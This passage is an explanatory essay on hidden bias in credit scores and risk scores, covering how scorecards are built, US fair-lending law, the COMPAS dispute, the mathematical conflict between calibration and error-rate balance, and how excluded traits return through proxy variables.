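# Hidden bias in credit scores and other automated scores: what each kind of evidence shows

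## How a credit score is made and why it looks objective

A credit score is a number, computed from a person's borrowing records, that ranks how likely the person is to fall seriously behind on a debt. Lenders in the United States use it to decide whom to approve, what interest to charge and whom to send offers to. The best-known version, Fair Isaac's FICO score, usually runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means lower risk. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and landlords use similar scores to rank patients, defendants, claimants and tenants.

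US law keeps race and sex out of credit score formulas, but average scores still differ a good deal between groups. The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that black and Hispanic Americans had lower average scores than non-Hispanic whites and Asians, and that people under 30 had lower scores than older people. Such gaps can come from differences in how often people repay, from records that are fuller for some people than for others, or from choices the score's builders made. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how a score is made.

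### From credit file to decision

Dana, an invented applicant, is 27 and wants to borrow $18,000 over five years to buy a car. The lender asks a credit-reporting agency for her file. Three national agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect these records, and the Federal Reserve describes four kinds of entry in them: credit accounts, with their balances, limits and late payments; public records such as bankruptcies; debts that have gone to a collection agency; and inquiries, which are earlier requests for the file. Dana has a credit card that she opened four years ago, with a limit of $3,000 and a balance of $1,650, as well as a store card and a small loan for furniture. She paid the credit card 30 days late once last year. Two other lenders have recently asked for her file. The file contains her date of birth and her addresses, but not her race, sex or marital status. No law requires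 anyone to report to the agencies, and Dana's landlord never has, so her file doesn't show that she has paid her rent on time for five years.

The formula that scores a loan applicant is built from other people's files. Its builder first needs a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Federal Reserve staff built their own model for the 2007 report and documented each step, which commercial firms rarely do. They took the files of 301,536 anonymous people from June 2003 and checked the same people again in December 2004. Anyone who had an account 90 or more days late, a bankruptcy, a repossession or a debt in collection between those dates counted as "bad", and people who had paid on time counted as "good".

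Of the people whom the Federal Reserve used to fit the model, 28.0 per cent turned out bad. This share, the base rate, varied widely with the kind of file. It was 64.7 per cent among people with three or more accounts and a serious blemish already on record, 7.4 per cent among people with three or more accounts and no such blemish, and 34.8 per cent among people with a thin file, which the staff defined as two accounts or fewer. The staff fitted a separate set of weights, or "scorecard", for each kind of file. Dana, with three accounts, falls under the scorecard for clean files. Without the store card she would have had a thin file, and the same late payment would have counted differently.

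Some people have too little on file for any score. In December 2020, 7.0 million adults had no credit record and another 25.4 million had one that could not support a score, together about one adult in eight. These are revised figures from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, as reproduced in *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) by AFSA, a lenders' trade association. The CFPB's correction roughly halved its old estimate of how many adults have no record and raised its estimate of those with a record but no score by almost as many people. According to the Federal Reserve, young adults, recent immigrants and the recently divorced or widowed are over-represented among people without robust records.

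With outcomes in hand, the builder looks for the entries in the earlier files that best separate the goods from the bads. The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of repaying:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that a person turns out good. Each x is 1 if the person's record falls in a certain range, for example "uses between 50 and 90 per cent of the card limit", and 0 if it does not. The b's are weights, and fitting the model means finding the weights that make the outcomes in the sample most probable. Because entries in a file overlap, a characteristic that predicts default well by itself may get little weight once a related one is in the model. The Federal Reserve's staff started with 312 characteristics and ended with 19 across the three scorecards. (To save computing costs they used a simpler linear equation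 in place of the logistic one.)

The last step turns the log-odds into a convenient number without changing anyone's rank. Suppose the builder lets 600 stand for odds of five goods to one bad, and adds 40 points each time the odds double:

score = 600 + 40 × log₂(odds / 5)

The weights then become points that anybody can add up. Dana's might look like this, with invented points and far fewer lines than the eight to fifteen characteristics of a typical model:

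| Characteristic | Dana's record | Her points | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 500 | 500 |
| Late payments in the past two years | One, 30 days late | 60 | 110 (none) |
| Share of card limit in use | 55 per cent | 25 | 60 (below 50 per cent) |
| Age of oldest account | Four years | 40 | 70 (eight years or more) |
| Recent inquiries | Two | 15 | 30 (none) |
| Total | | 640 | 770 |

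A score of 640 on this scale means odds of ten to one that a borrower will repay as agreed, so the model predicts that one in eleven people with records like Dana's will not.

Before anyone relies on such a model, the builder tests it on people whose files it was not fitted to. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a random defaulter has a riskier score than a random repayer. Suppose two defaulters scored 580 and 640, and three repayers scored 620, 660 and 720. The defaulter has the lower, riskier score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is five sixths, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores and would stay at 0.83 if everyone lost 100 points, so a model can rank people well and still be wrong about how many of them will default.

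The Federal Reserve used a related measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of bads and the share of goods below that score. Its model reached 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, in line with commercial scores, but only 53.4 among people with clean files. So part of the model's overall accuracy came from the easy task of separating people with serious past blemishes from people without them.

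Dana's lender turns her score of 640 into a decision with a cut-off, the score below which it refuses applicants. Banks set their cut-offs according to how much risk they are willing to take, as the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) explains. For example, if Dana's lender earns $1,200 on a good loan and loses $8,500 on a bad one, it breaks even at about seven good loans for every bad one. That corresponds to a score of 620, so Dana gets her loan. A competitor that also loses $8,500 on a bad loan but earns only $700 on a good one needs about twelve good loans for every bad one. That corresponds to a score of 651, so the competitor turns her down.

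Many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate, giving their staff rate sheets that match bands of scores to rates. Suppose this lender charges 11 per cent between 620 and 659 and 8 per cent from 660 upwards. Dana pays $391 a month, while someone in the higher band pays $365, a difference of nearly $1,600 over five years. If she had paid $200 off her credit card before applying, her balance would have dropped below half of her limit, and she would have scored 675 and got the lower rate.

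### From loan officers to scorecards

For most of the history of consumer credit, a loan officer decided whether to lend by reading the application and forming an opinion of the applicant. The officer could consult a credit bureau, but bureaus were then local firms that gathered some of their information from newspapers, court proceedings and neighbourhood gossip, according to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), a history that draws on interviews with early employees of Fair Isaac. A few mail-order and finance companies tried statistical methods in the 1940s and 1950s. William Fair and Earl Isaac, two operations researchers who had founded their firm in 1956, turned the idea into a commercial product. They wrote to fifty large lenders, and one replied. That lender, a St. Louis finance company called American Investment, had the first commercially produced scorecards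 by 1958.

The scorecards were printed cards, used by clerks with no statistical training and no calculator. The clerk asked the applicant each question, found the answer in a table, wrote down the points and added them up at the end, so the model had to work by addition alone. The data came from loan offices' handwritten ledger cards, which analysts photographed page by page. Women working at home were paid a few cents a file to turn the entries into codes. One of them told Poon that the work took interpretation, because no ledger recorded in plain English that a man had been 30 days late three times.

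Each scorecard was built from one lender's files and applied only to that lender, so an applicant's estimated risk depended on that lender's past customers. This changed in the late 1980s, when Fair Isaac and its competitors began to compute scores from the credit agencies' national files and to sell the scores themselves. The FICO score is one of these later scores.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 came after the printed card and before the national score. Congress passed it to remedy widespread discrimination against women who sought credit, and later added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, 2026). Traits on which the law forbids discrimination are called protected characteristics. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on such a trait, or on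 an intended stand-in for it, as when a lender takes points off an applicant for being a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. Traditionally, a lender could defend such a rule by showing that it served a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. Federal regulators dropped disparate impact from their rules under the Act in 2026, but *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not settle what the Act itself prohibits.

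Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, gave scoring an official standing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022) classifies every method of evaluating applicants as either an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system" or "judgmental". To qualify as the first, a system must be based on data about creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and its purpose must be to evaluate applicants with respect to the creditor's legitimate business interests. The builder must use accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it, and the creditor must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if its predictions weaken. Meeting this standard lets a lender use age as a predictive factor, but a lender may not put race, religion, national origin or sex into any scoring system, as the Federal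 Reserve (2010) explained in testimony.

Scoring had an advantage for anyone worried about prejudice, because a scorecard gives identical files identical points. A loan officer who distrusted women or black applicants could find a reason to refuse them in almost any file, and nobody could easily show that a white man with the same file would have fared better. The Federal Reserve also notes that officers often used a series of hurdles and rejected an application that failed any one of them, while a scorecard lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. An officer who refused everyone with a late payment in the past year would have refused Dana without looking at anything else. Scoring was also cheap, since a model costs little more to run on millions of applications than on hundreds, and this let lenders compete for customers far from their branches.

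The evidence that scoring reduced discrimination is weaker than the argument that it should. The Federal Reserve concluded only that scoring probably makes evaluations more consistent and so "may help diminish" the influence of race and other forbidden factors. Most comparisons of scoring with human judgement were proprietary and many years old. Credit did become more widely available in the decades when scoring spread, both overall and for the major racial and ethnic groups, but Federal Reserve staff found no compelling evidence that scoring had affected any one group markedly more than the others. Poon observes that the early scorecards reproduced and refined a lender's past choices, because the sample consisted of customers the lender had already accepted. Where loan officers had turned a group away, the lender had few records of how its members repaid loans.

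### Three senses of "objective"

People who call a score objective may mean that it applies the same rule to everyone, that someone has checked its predictions against what happened, or that nobody's values went into it. Credit scores have a strong claim to being objective in the first two senses, but almost none in the third.

Two people with the same entries in the same agency's files get the same score from the same model, whoever they are and whoever handles their applications. This uniformity has two small limits. Each agency holds slightly different records, so Dana may have three different FICO scores on the same day, and the model weighs entries differently for people with little credit history than for people with a long one.

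Scores are also routinely checked against outcomes, and they predict default well. In Fair Isaac figures reproduced by the Federal Reserve, about 40 per cent of new accounts went seriously bad among people with scores below 520, compared with less than 1 per cent among people with scores of 760 or above. In its own analysis, the Federal Reserve found that default fell as scores rose within every major demographic group. It is harder to tell whether a score is equally accurate for each group, because there are several ways to measure this and they can conflict. Every such check also takes the target variable for granted, so it can show how well a model predicts "90 days late" but not whether that was the right thing to predict.

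The people who build a credit score choose what counts as a bad borrower. Poon writes that the line between good and bad was "flexible" in the early days. One lender might draw it at a single missed payment, another at two in twelve months, and another at three months without any payment. The Federal Reserve drew it at 90 days and left out most people who had been 30 or 60 days late, as "indeterminate". It forgave a single 30-day lapse like Dana's. A lender that counted any missed payment would have classed her as bad and fitted its weights accordingly. Its staff also followed a common industry practice and treated any new debt in collection as a bad outcome. Since collection agencies handle medical and utility bills as well as loans, a person could repay every loan on time and still count as a defaulter because of a hospital bill.

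The observation period was also a choice. Commercial builders most often use 24 months, but the Federal Reserve used 18, mainly because Congress had set a deadline for the report. It classified people rather than individual accounts, so one bad card outweighed any number of loans in good standing. It added a characteristic only if doing so improved a measure of accuracy by at least 0.75 per cent, a threshold its own staff called somewhat arbitrary. These decisions were reasonable, but equally competent builders could have made different ones.

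The original sample had 301,536 people, but the staff fitted their weights to only 200,437 of them, after setting aside the indeterminate cases and the files too sparse to score. Black people, younger people and residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to have a score. The weights therefore describe repayment among people who were already established in the credit system, and lenders apply them to newcomers.

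Lenders can even choose which score to use. For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most conventional US mortgages from lenders, accepted scores from only one model, Classic FICO, according to their regulator, the FHFA. Since September 2026, every approved lender has been free to use a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, instead, as The Mortgage Reports describes. The newer models include on-time rent payments and "trended" data, which show how a person's balances have changed over time, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). If Dana's landlord began to report her rent, it could help her with one lender but not with another.

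Choosing the cut-off is the plainest value judgement in the process. At Dana's score of 640, the model predicts ten repayers for each defaulter, so a lender that refuses everyone at that score turns away ten people who would have repaid to avoid one who would not. Lenders can use statistics to estimate that ratio, but not to decide how many good borrowers it is acceptable to refuse to avoid a bad one. In practice they decide by their own profits and losses, which is how Dana's lender arrived at a cut-off of 620 and its competitor at 651. Regulation B explicitly allows this. The business interests that a sound scoring system may serve include "minimizing bad debt losses and operating expenses in accordance with the creditor's business judgment". The regulation's examples do not mention the harm to people who are refused but would have repaid.

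## Mathematical results: fairness measures that cannot all be met

When two groups have different base rates, such as different rates of default, an imperfect score that passes one common test of fairness must fail another. The reliable borrowers whom a cut-off turns away may come mostly from one group, which looks like bias. The lender can answer that it applied the same cut-off to everybody and that a given score indicates the same risk in either group. Both views appeared in a 2016 public dispute about a score used in criminal courts, and researchers soon proved that both can be correct about the same score.

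### Three measures on one example

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 20 per cent will default, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 40 per cent will. For simplicity, the score is the applicant's estimated chance of default, so a higher score means more risk, the reverse of a FICO score. Every applicant scores either 10 or 60 per cent, and the lender refuses everyone who scores 60 per cent.

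| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 60 per cent, refused | 200 | 600 |
| – would default | 120 | 360 |
| – would repay | 80 | 240 |
| Rated 10 per cent, approved | 800 | 400 |
| – will default | 80 | 40 |
| – will repay | 720 | 360 |

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the reference group's:

adverse impact ratio = P(approved | B) / P(approved | A)

Here the ratio is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50. Under the "four-fifths rule", practitioners often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that this is a crude test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The ratio does not measure who repays. A lender who could predict every default would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, for a ratio of 0.75, which is still below 0.8.

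Calibration means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate, whichever group they belong to. In its strict form, that rate must also equal the score:

P(default | score = s, group = g) = s, for every score s and group g

The scores in the example are calibrated, because the share of people who default matches the rating in both groups. Of the people rated 60 per cent, 120 out of 200 default in group A and 360 out of 600 in group B. Of those rated 10 per cent, 80 out of 800 default in group A and 40 out of 400 in group B.

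Balance starts from the outcome instead. It requires that people who later behave the same way receive the same scores on average:

average score of repayers in A = average score of repayers in B
average score of defaulters in A = average score of defaulters in B

The example meets neither condition. Of group A's 800 repayers, 80 are rated 60 per cent and 720 are rated 10 per cent, so their average rating is 15 per cent. Group B's repayers average 30 per cent. Defaulters average 40 per cent in group A and 55 per cent in group B.

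When the lender applies a cut-off, balance depends on the error rates in each group. The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses. It is 10 per cent in group A (80 out of 800) and 40 per cent in group B (240 out of 600). The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, and it is higher in group A, at 40 per cent compared with 10 per cent in group B. Repayers in group B are therefore four times as likely to be refused as those in group A, even though the score means the same thing in both groups.

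### The dispute over COMPAS

The COMPAS score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts and officials in many US states use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its developer, then called Northpointe, based it on 137 questions, none about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued in *Machine Bias* that the score was biased against black defendants.

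For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the defendants awaiting trial and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They found errors in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and other minor matters. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above as "higher risk".

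| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among people who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score. The scores fail the balance measure in the same way as those in the lending example.

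That July, Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the charge of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), after checking the scores with logistic regression and finding them well calibrated by race. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman explains that the two sides worked in opposite directions, with Northpointe starting from people's scores and checking whether they reoffended, and ProPublica starting from whether people reoffended and checking how they had been scored.

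Critics of ProPublica's analysis thought that a score of 5 was too low a threshold for "higher risk". But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein 2019) found a more serious error in ProPublica's data processing, which left too many reoffenders in the sample and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error changes the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica based its case on.

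### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal error rates followed from the very property that Northpointe was defending. Her proof is a piece of bookkeeping that works for any yes-or-no decision. In terms of lending, let a group have N people and a base rate p, so that pN of them will default. The lender catches all of these except the share given by the false negative rate (FNR), and so it refuses p(1 − FNR)N defaulters. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of refused people who would have defaulted. For every defaulter refused, then, the lender also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV repayers. Multiplying the two gives the number of repayers refused, and dividing by the number of repayers, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

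FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the lending example, precision is 60 per cent in both groups. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.40 for group B, matching the counts in the table.

If precision is the same in both groups, the middle term is the same, but the first term, the odds of default, differs whenever base rates differ. The two groups therefore cannot match on both error rates unless the lender never refuses a repayer. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same precision (61 per cent) and false negative rate (37 per cent) for each group as for all defendants together, the false positive rate would still have been 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would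 have remained.

The lender in the example could close the gap by refusing only 150 of the 600 people in group B rated 60 per cent, chosen at random. This would bring the share of repayers refused in group B down to 10 per cent and leave precision at 60 per cent. But the lender would approve 78 per cent of group B's defaulters, against 40 per cent of group A's. It would make 450 more loans to members of group B, of which 180 would be repaid and 270 would not. It would also approve people in group B whom it would have refused in group A with the same score. If the groups were defined by race or sex, that would ordinarily be disparate treatment. Sharad Goel, a statistician who works on such measures, warns in a talk abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. People who default on a loan may well be worse off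 than if they had never received it.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version that needs no cut-off. A score can be calibrated within both groups and balanced for both repayers and defaulters only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof takes two steps. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of defaulters in it. In group A, for instance, 200 people at 0.6 and 800 at 0.1 add up to 200, which is how many default. Now let x be the average score of the repayers and y the average score of the defaulters. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

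(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Group A satisfies this equation with 0.15 = 0.25 × 0.60, and group B with 0.30 = 0.667 × 0.45. Balance would require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, x would then have to equal two different multiples of 1 − y, which is possible only if x and 1 − y are both zero. The scores would then predict perfectly, with every defaulter at 100 per cent and every repayer at zero.

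In the other exception, when base rates are equal, at least one score always passes every test, because the builder can give everyone the base rate. That score cannot distinguish between people, though, and a more informative one may still fail a balance test.

The theorem covers scores of any kind, including a loan officer's estimates, scores that use group membership and scores that assign some people at random. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can almost meet all the conditions only if the groups have almost equal base rates or the score predicts almost perfectly. Northpointe had made a related point in its reply to ProPublica, saying that equal error rates are hard to achieve when base rates differ significantly. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the exceptions, any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias".

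### A calibrated score can hide bias

Calibration is easier to achieve than balance, and a lender can use a calibrated score and still treat a group very badly. Suppose the lender keeps its scores for group A but gives everyone in group B the same score, 40 per cent. The new score is calibrated, since 40 per cent of group B will default. If the lender moves its cut-off to 30 per cent, it still refuses 200 people in group A, but it now refuses all 1,000 in group B, including the 600 who would have repaid. The adverse impact ratio falls from 0.50 to zero.

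The lender has done this by discarding information that its earlier score used to identify 400 people in group B who were as safe as the people it approves in group A. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey, compares the tactic to redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods without looking at individual applicants. It adds that nobody can detect the tactic from scores and outcomes alone. A low AUC would be a clue, since giving everyone in group B the same score ranks them no better than guessing. But it would not show whether the lender had ignored useful records or never had any.

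A score can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. If a lender has less information about one group, a calibrated score will cluster that group's members around their average. If that average is below the cut-off, the score can't identify the reliable people in the group for approval.

### Which measure expresses fairness?

The dispute cannot be settled by the widely accepted principle that fairness means treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that both sides can appeal to it, because two people can be alike in their scores or alike in what they go on to do. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a more exact principle, that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. If only a failure to repay can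 justify a refusal, this principle requires that repayers in both groups face the same risk of refusal, so the lender in the example is being unfair. The lender is not being unfair if the evidence available at the time of the decision is enough to justify a refusal.

The best-known argument against balance is a thought experiment in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then sent at random to one of two rooms. Someone predicts how each coin will land by reading its label. The number on the label is the person's risk score, and the prediction is heads if that number is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict as well, and it is hard to see how this one could be unfair to anyone because of the room they are in.

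Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The people who get heads have an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B. The false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, and the false negative rate is 10 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B. Hedden checks eleven proposed criteria of fairness, and his procedure fails all of them except calibration. It fails the others because every label in room B is close to 0.5, while most people in room A are easier to predict. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) had raised the same difficulty, called inframarginality, about error rates in real decisions.

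Hedden concludes that none of the failed criteria is a necessary condition of fairness. One clear case of a fair procedure that violates them is enough to prove this, even if the case is artificial. He admits that real groups are different, since race and sex have a history of oppression and influence the features that people bring to a score. But he also offers a version closer to lending, in which a perfectly calibrated formula scores borrowers whose records reflect past injustice, and the borrowers are then assigned at random to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, even though nobody has been harmed because of the room they are in.

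Several philosophers reply that this does not carry over to the scores people care about. A credit score applies patterns found in other people's files, whereas a label in the coin case describes the person's own coin. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper in which she and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. David Gray Grant, whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points to a burden absent from the coin case. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are reliable find it hard to show it. The 240 repayers refused in group B are in that position.

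Hellman makes a positive case for balance, or something close to it. She argues that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe, while fairness is mostly about what to do, which depends on how bad the possible mistakes are as well as on the evidence. In one of her examples, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies but treats the baby anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that a man threw a punch should hold him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse error than making one pay damages.

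Hellman therefore looks at how a score's errors are divided between false positives and false negatives. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but only a balance of probabilities to convict black defendants, would be discriminating. She suggests that the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is another way to express a standard of proof. In ProPublica's figures that ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as though someone had decided that wrongly flagging a white defendant was worse than wrongly flagging a black one.

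She concedes that the appearance can mislead. A group's error rates combine people against whom the evidence is strong with people against whom it is weak. If one group has more people with high estimated risks, its false positive rate will tend to be higher even when the decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone. So for Hellman an unequal ratio suggests unfairness but is not itself unfair. It is a reason to check whether the records are accurate and whether the score compounds an earlier injustice, for example by marking people down for leaving school early when their schools were bad.

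Hellman and Hedden both allow that a failure of balance may be evidence of unfairness, so they are closer here than their conclusions suggest. They disagree more about calibration. Hedden finds it compelling because without it the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group. Hellman thinks fairness depends on the direction of the error. For example, an exam may measure men's knowledge less accurately than women's because it gives unprepared men good grades, which is hardly unfair to men as a group.

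Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated for some of them will be miscalibrated for others. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, since for any other score one can form a group of exactly those people it was wrong about. This problem arose in practice with COMPAS, which was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. In ProPublica's analysis, 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Judges who saw "high risk" beside a black woman's name could rely on the label if they thought of the defendant as black, but not if they thought of her as a woman. Statisticians call this the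 reference class problem, and Hu argues that it also affects balance and the other group measures.

Other proposals try to avoid the conflict. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes applying the measures to matched pairs of people who are similar in everything except group membership. This assumes that race or sex can be separated from the traits that go with it. Critics reject that assumption because they see being steered into certain neighbourhoods, schools or jobs as part of what race and sex are. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone count a model as unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builder could improve it without making predictions for others unreasonably worse. Under their test, the lender that rated all of group B at 40 per cent is unfair, even though its scores are calibrated.

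The coin case shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. It doesn't justify a lender in ignoring them, because race is not assigned at random and a lender knows far less about its applicants than a label reveals about a coin. A lender needs calibration to apply one cut-off consistently, but the redlining example shows that a calibrated score can still be unfair.

### What the theorems take as given

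The theorems concern recorded outcomes, and records can be wrong in ways that differ between groups. COMPAS was checked against arrests because there is no complete record of the crimes people commit. Hellman recalls a Supreme Court case from the 1970s about a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state defended the law by citing higher arrest rates for drunk driving among young men. Justice Brennan was not persuaded, reasoning that reckless young men ended up in the arrest statistics while young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

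Suppose that in each of two groups, 400 out of 1,000 people commit another crime, but the police arrest all 400 in group B and only 200 in group A. The recorded base rates are then 20 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B, the same as in the lending example. A score calibrated to arrests would rate group B as riskier on average, although the two groups offend at the same rate. The score would pass every calibration test based on the arrest data, and its unequal error rates would look mathematically unavoidable because of the theorem. Credit records have a similar problem. Because hospital bills in collection were counted as defaults, the Federal Reserve's base rates depended partly on who had medical debts.

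The theorems also do not show how large a conflict will be. If the base rates in the example were 20 and 21 per cent, and precision and the false negative rate were the same in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10.0 and 10.6 per cent, a difference few people would notice. Researchers have to measure the size of the conflict for a real score, as they have done for US credit scores by linking credit files to census records. No proof can explain why base rates differ, since the algebra is the same whether group B defaults more often because its members have less secure jobs or because earlier lenders charged them more.

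## Models rebuilt on loan data: how excluded characteristics return through other variables

To learn why one group scores worse than another, researchers can build their own credit score. They take records of past loans, leave out race and sex as a lender would have to, fit a model that predicts default, and compare its ratings across groups. They can then add race back, remove a suspect variable or change the statistical method, and see whether the gap changes. Such studies show that the remaining variables still carry some information about an excluded characteristic. They also show that a more accurate model can widen the gap between groups while making little use of that information.

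### A district that stands in for income

Suppose 1,000 members of group A and 1,000 members of group B live in two districts. North is 80 per cent group A, and South is 80 per cent group B. In both groups, 10 per cent of high earners and 30 per cent of low earners default, so people with the same income carry the same risk whatever their group. But in both districts, 75 per cent of group A are high earners, compared with 25 per cent of group B.

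| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 650 | 350 |
| – will default | 65 | 35 |
| Low earners | 350 | 650 |
| – will default | 105 | 195 |
| Default rate | 17 per cent | 23 per cent |

A lender that knows only where people live will give everyone in North a 17 per cent chance of defaulting and everyone in South a 23 per cent chance. A high earner in South has only a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, but the lender charges them as if it were 23 per cent. Of group B's 250 high earners, 200 live in South, compared with 150 of group A's 750. The largest overcharge therefore falls mostly on high earners in group B, even though the lender has no record of anyone's group.

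Once the lender adds income to the model, the weight on district falls to zero, because high earners default at 10 per cent in both districts and low earners at 30 per cent in both.

A researcher who knows people's groups can also expose the problem by fitting the model to group A alone. Members of group A default at 15 per cent in both North and South, so district doesn't predict default among them. It predicts default in the whole population only because it indicates a person's group. Income still predicts default within group A, as it would in a town with a single group. In 2007 the Federal Reserve similarly asked whether any of the characteristics in credit scores had a "differential effect" on particular groups.

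Adding income to the model corrects individual ratings but widens the gap between the groups' average ratings. When the model uses district alone, the average rating is 18.2 per cent in group A and 21.8 per cent in group B. When it also uses income, the averages are 15 and 25 per cent, which are the groups' actual default rates. The lender could close the gap by deleting both variables and rating everybody at 20 per cent, but it would then charge all 1,000 high earners for twice their actual risk.

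The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst use the term "redundant encodings" for cases in which other data encode membership in a protected group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the case of a bank whose system learns to mark down applicants from a certain postcode, and quotes Barocas and Selbst's conclusion that lenders can protect such groups only by making all their decisions less accurate. In the example, this is true of income but not of district, since replacing district with income made the ratings more accurate and ended the overcharge. The replacement did not reduce the difference between the groups' averages.

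### What counts as a proxy

District and income are both proxies in the broad sense, since each partly reveals a person's group. Four in five residents of South belong to group B, and so do three in four low earners. A lender that excluded every such variable would have little information left for judging applicants, so lawyers and regulators have looked for narrower definitions of a proxy.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers counted a variable as a proxy only if its power to predict the outcome came entirely from its association with the group. By that definition, district is a proxy but income is not. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz use a broader definition. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as saying that proxy discrimination occurs when a neutral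 practice is useful "at least in part" because it produces a disparate impact. The FDIC has described a proxy as a factor "so highly correlated with a prohibited basis" that it serves as one.

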